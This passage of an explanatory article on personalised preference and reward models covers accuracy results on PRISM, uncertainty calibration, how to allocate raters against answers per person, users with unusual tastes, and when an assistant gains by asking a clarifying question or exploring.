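| Lee and colleagues | Real (PRISM) | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | Real (PRISM) | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | Real (rating summaries of Reddit posts) | 68.2% | 69.8% |

In each case the best personalised model was the researchers' own. Most of the other personalised models did no better than the single model on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues tested the method from Poddar and colleagues, it did slightly worse than the single model on every dataset.

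One likely reason is that PRISM has only about six conversations per person. Real tastes may also be harder to sum up in a few weights, or people may choose less consistently than simulated users do. We can't tell how much better than 65% any model could do without knowing how often these people would repeat their own choices.

A personalised model can still be useful if it accounts for its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues represent each user's possible tastes as a probability distribution, which stays wide when the user has given few or inconsistent answers. In one of their examples, two users both answered consistently, but the model's uncertainty was much higher for the user with three answers than for the one with 19. On PRISM, the model's probabilities differed from how often its predictions were correct by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single model.

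### More people or more answers from each

A company that can pay for 1,000 answers has to decide how many people to ask. Barreto and colleagues studied how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on people in general. Write *m* for the number of people, *n* for the number of answers from each, *W* for how much the error varies between one person's answers and *B* for how much the average error varies between people. The variance of the estimated error is then

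$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right).$$

If *W* is 4 and *B* is 1, for example, the same 1,000 answers can be worth very different amounts:

| People | Answers from each | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

More answers per person reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited answers from ten people, the variance would still be 0.1, because ten people may not resemble everyone else. By this measure, the best approach is to ask as many people as possible for one answer each.

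However, one answer per person can't show which preferences go together. If one person wants detail and another wants examples, that doesn't show whether people who want detail also tend to want examples. The system needs this information to infer several preferences from a new user's first answer, so a company would want several answers from each of a large number of people.

A model can also fit its training users too closely to predict new users well. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an earlier method called PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices by the simulated users it had trained on, but only 81.1% by new ones. The single model predicted 90.5% for new users, so PReF's personalisation made the forecasts for them worse.

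### Users who resemble nobody in the data

Recommender systems researchers call users with unusual tastes "grey sheep". *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) describes them as a severe problem for systems that rely on similar users, because grey sheep have few or none.

A low-dimensional model can fail such a person in two ways. First, the person may combine familiar preferences in an unfamiliar way. In the opening example, someone who wants brief answers but likes examples will seem to want detail after asking for an example. The assistant can easily correct this mistake by asking about length or noticing when the user complains.

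The other failure is harder to correct. Suppose a user likes answers in the form of a story, and nobody in the training data cared about this. The program will not have learned a feature for it. If a story and an essay score the same on every feature that the program does have, then

$$\phi(x, y_{\text{story}}) = \phi(x, y_{\text{essay}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_u(x, y_{\text{story}}) = r_u(x, y_{\text{essay}})$$

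whatever weights the user has. The program will put the chance that this user prefers the story at 50%, even after a thousand choices of stories over essays. This is a practical limit, because retraining with a new feature would remove it, but no number of further answers would help until then.

Preferences that are merely uncommon cause a milder version of the problem. *PAFO* (2026) finds that reward models are substantially less accurate for people with minority preferences, since training mostly rewards a model for getting the majority right. To correct this, it sorts the data into groups, from the least to the most common preferences, and trains a separate model for each, which raises the reference class problem again. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) instead separates what all users have in common from how they differ, and analyses each part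 separately.

These systems may serve their worst-off users better than the reported accuracy suggests. Cai and colleagues report that for the 10% of new PRISM users whom even their own model predicted worst, it was right only about 38% of the time, which is below chance. But they identified these users by their low scores. If every user had ten test questions and the model had the same 65% chance of getting each one right, the worst tenth would still score about 37% through bad luck alone. Some people probably are harder to predict than others, but this figure doesn't show it.

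### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, and an assistant that asks too many is annoying. In the opening example, an assistant that asks nothing should give everyone a brief answer, which is right 60% of the time. If it offers an example first, it should give a detailed answer to the 40% who accept and a brief one to everyone else. It will then be right

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

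of the time. The question adds 0.16, so it is worth asking if the trouble it causes the user costs less than 0.16 of a correct answer.

Barreto and colleagues describe the most that any question could add. They compare picking one of two answers for a random user before and after finding out who the user is. Picking afterwards is never worse, and it is much better when users disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a player who picks without knowing the user will be wrong almost half the time. In the opening example, knowing for certain whether the user wants detail would raise the assistant's accuracy from 60% to 100%, so the offer of an example provides 40% of the possible benefit.

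A second question usually adds less. If the assistant also asks about technical depth, its accuracy rises only from 76% to 78.8%. The whole gain comes from users who accepted the example. For them, accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, because a "no" to technical depth changes the best guess from detail to brevity. For users who declined the example, brevity remains the best guess whatever they say about technical depth. The assistant should therefore ask the second question only of users who accepted the example, and only if the gain of 7 percentage points outweighs the burden of answering.

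Two questions sometimes help when one would not. In the back-pain example, the plain answer remained the best guess even after a user had picked the technical version once. But if the assistant offers a similar choice twice, and the two picks are independent given what the user wants, a user who picks the technical version both times is 69% likely to want it. Giving those users the technical answer would raise the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 94.5%. A system that considers only one question at a time would never ask the first, because one answer would not change its guess.

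So far, every mistake has counted as equally bad. Often one mistake is easier to fix than the other, and a default that risks only the easier one can make the question unnecessary. Suppose a user who wanted detail but got a brief answer can press a button for more, at a loss of 0.2, while a user who wanted brevity but got three pages suffers the full loss of 1. Giving everyone the brief answer then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The brief answer is still the better choice even if a user accepts the example, with an expected loss of 0.14 compared with 0.30 for the detailed one, so the assistant has no reason to ask.

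Asking about a user's preference is more useful if the user will return. If someone asks ten similar questions and wants the same kind of answer each time, offering an example once at the start is worth up to 1.6 correct answers, compared with 0.16 for a single question.

Instead of asking, a system can try something it doesn't expect to be the best choice and see how the user reacts, which researchers call exploration. Suppose users always object to a long answer they didn't want, but never comment on a brief one, even when they wanted more. An assistant that gives only brief answers will be right for the 60% of users who prefer them, but will never find out who they are. If it gives a detailed answer first, that answer will be right for only 40% of users, but the assistant will then know what each user wants and can get every later answer right. On average, this loses 0.2 correct answers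 on the first question and gains 0.4 on each later one, so the assistant comes out ahead unless the user asks only one question.
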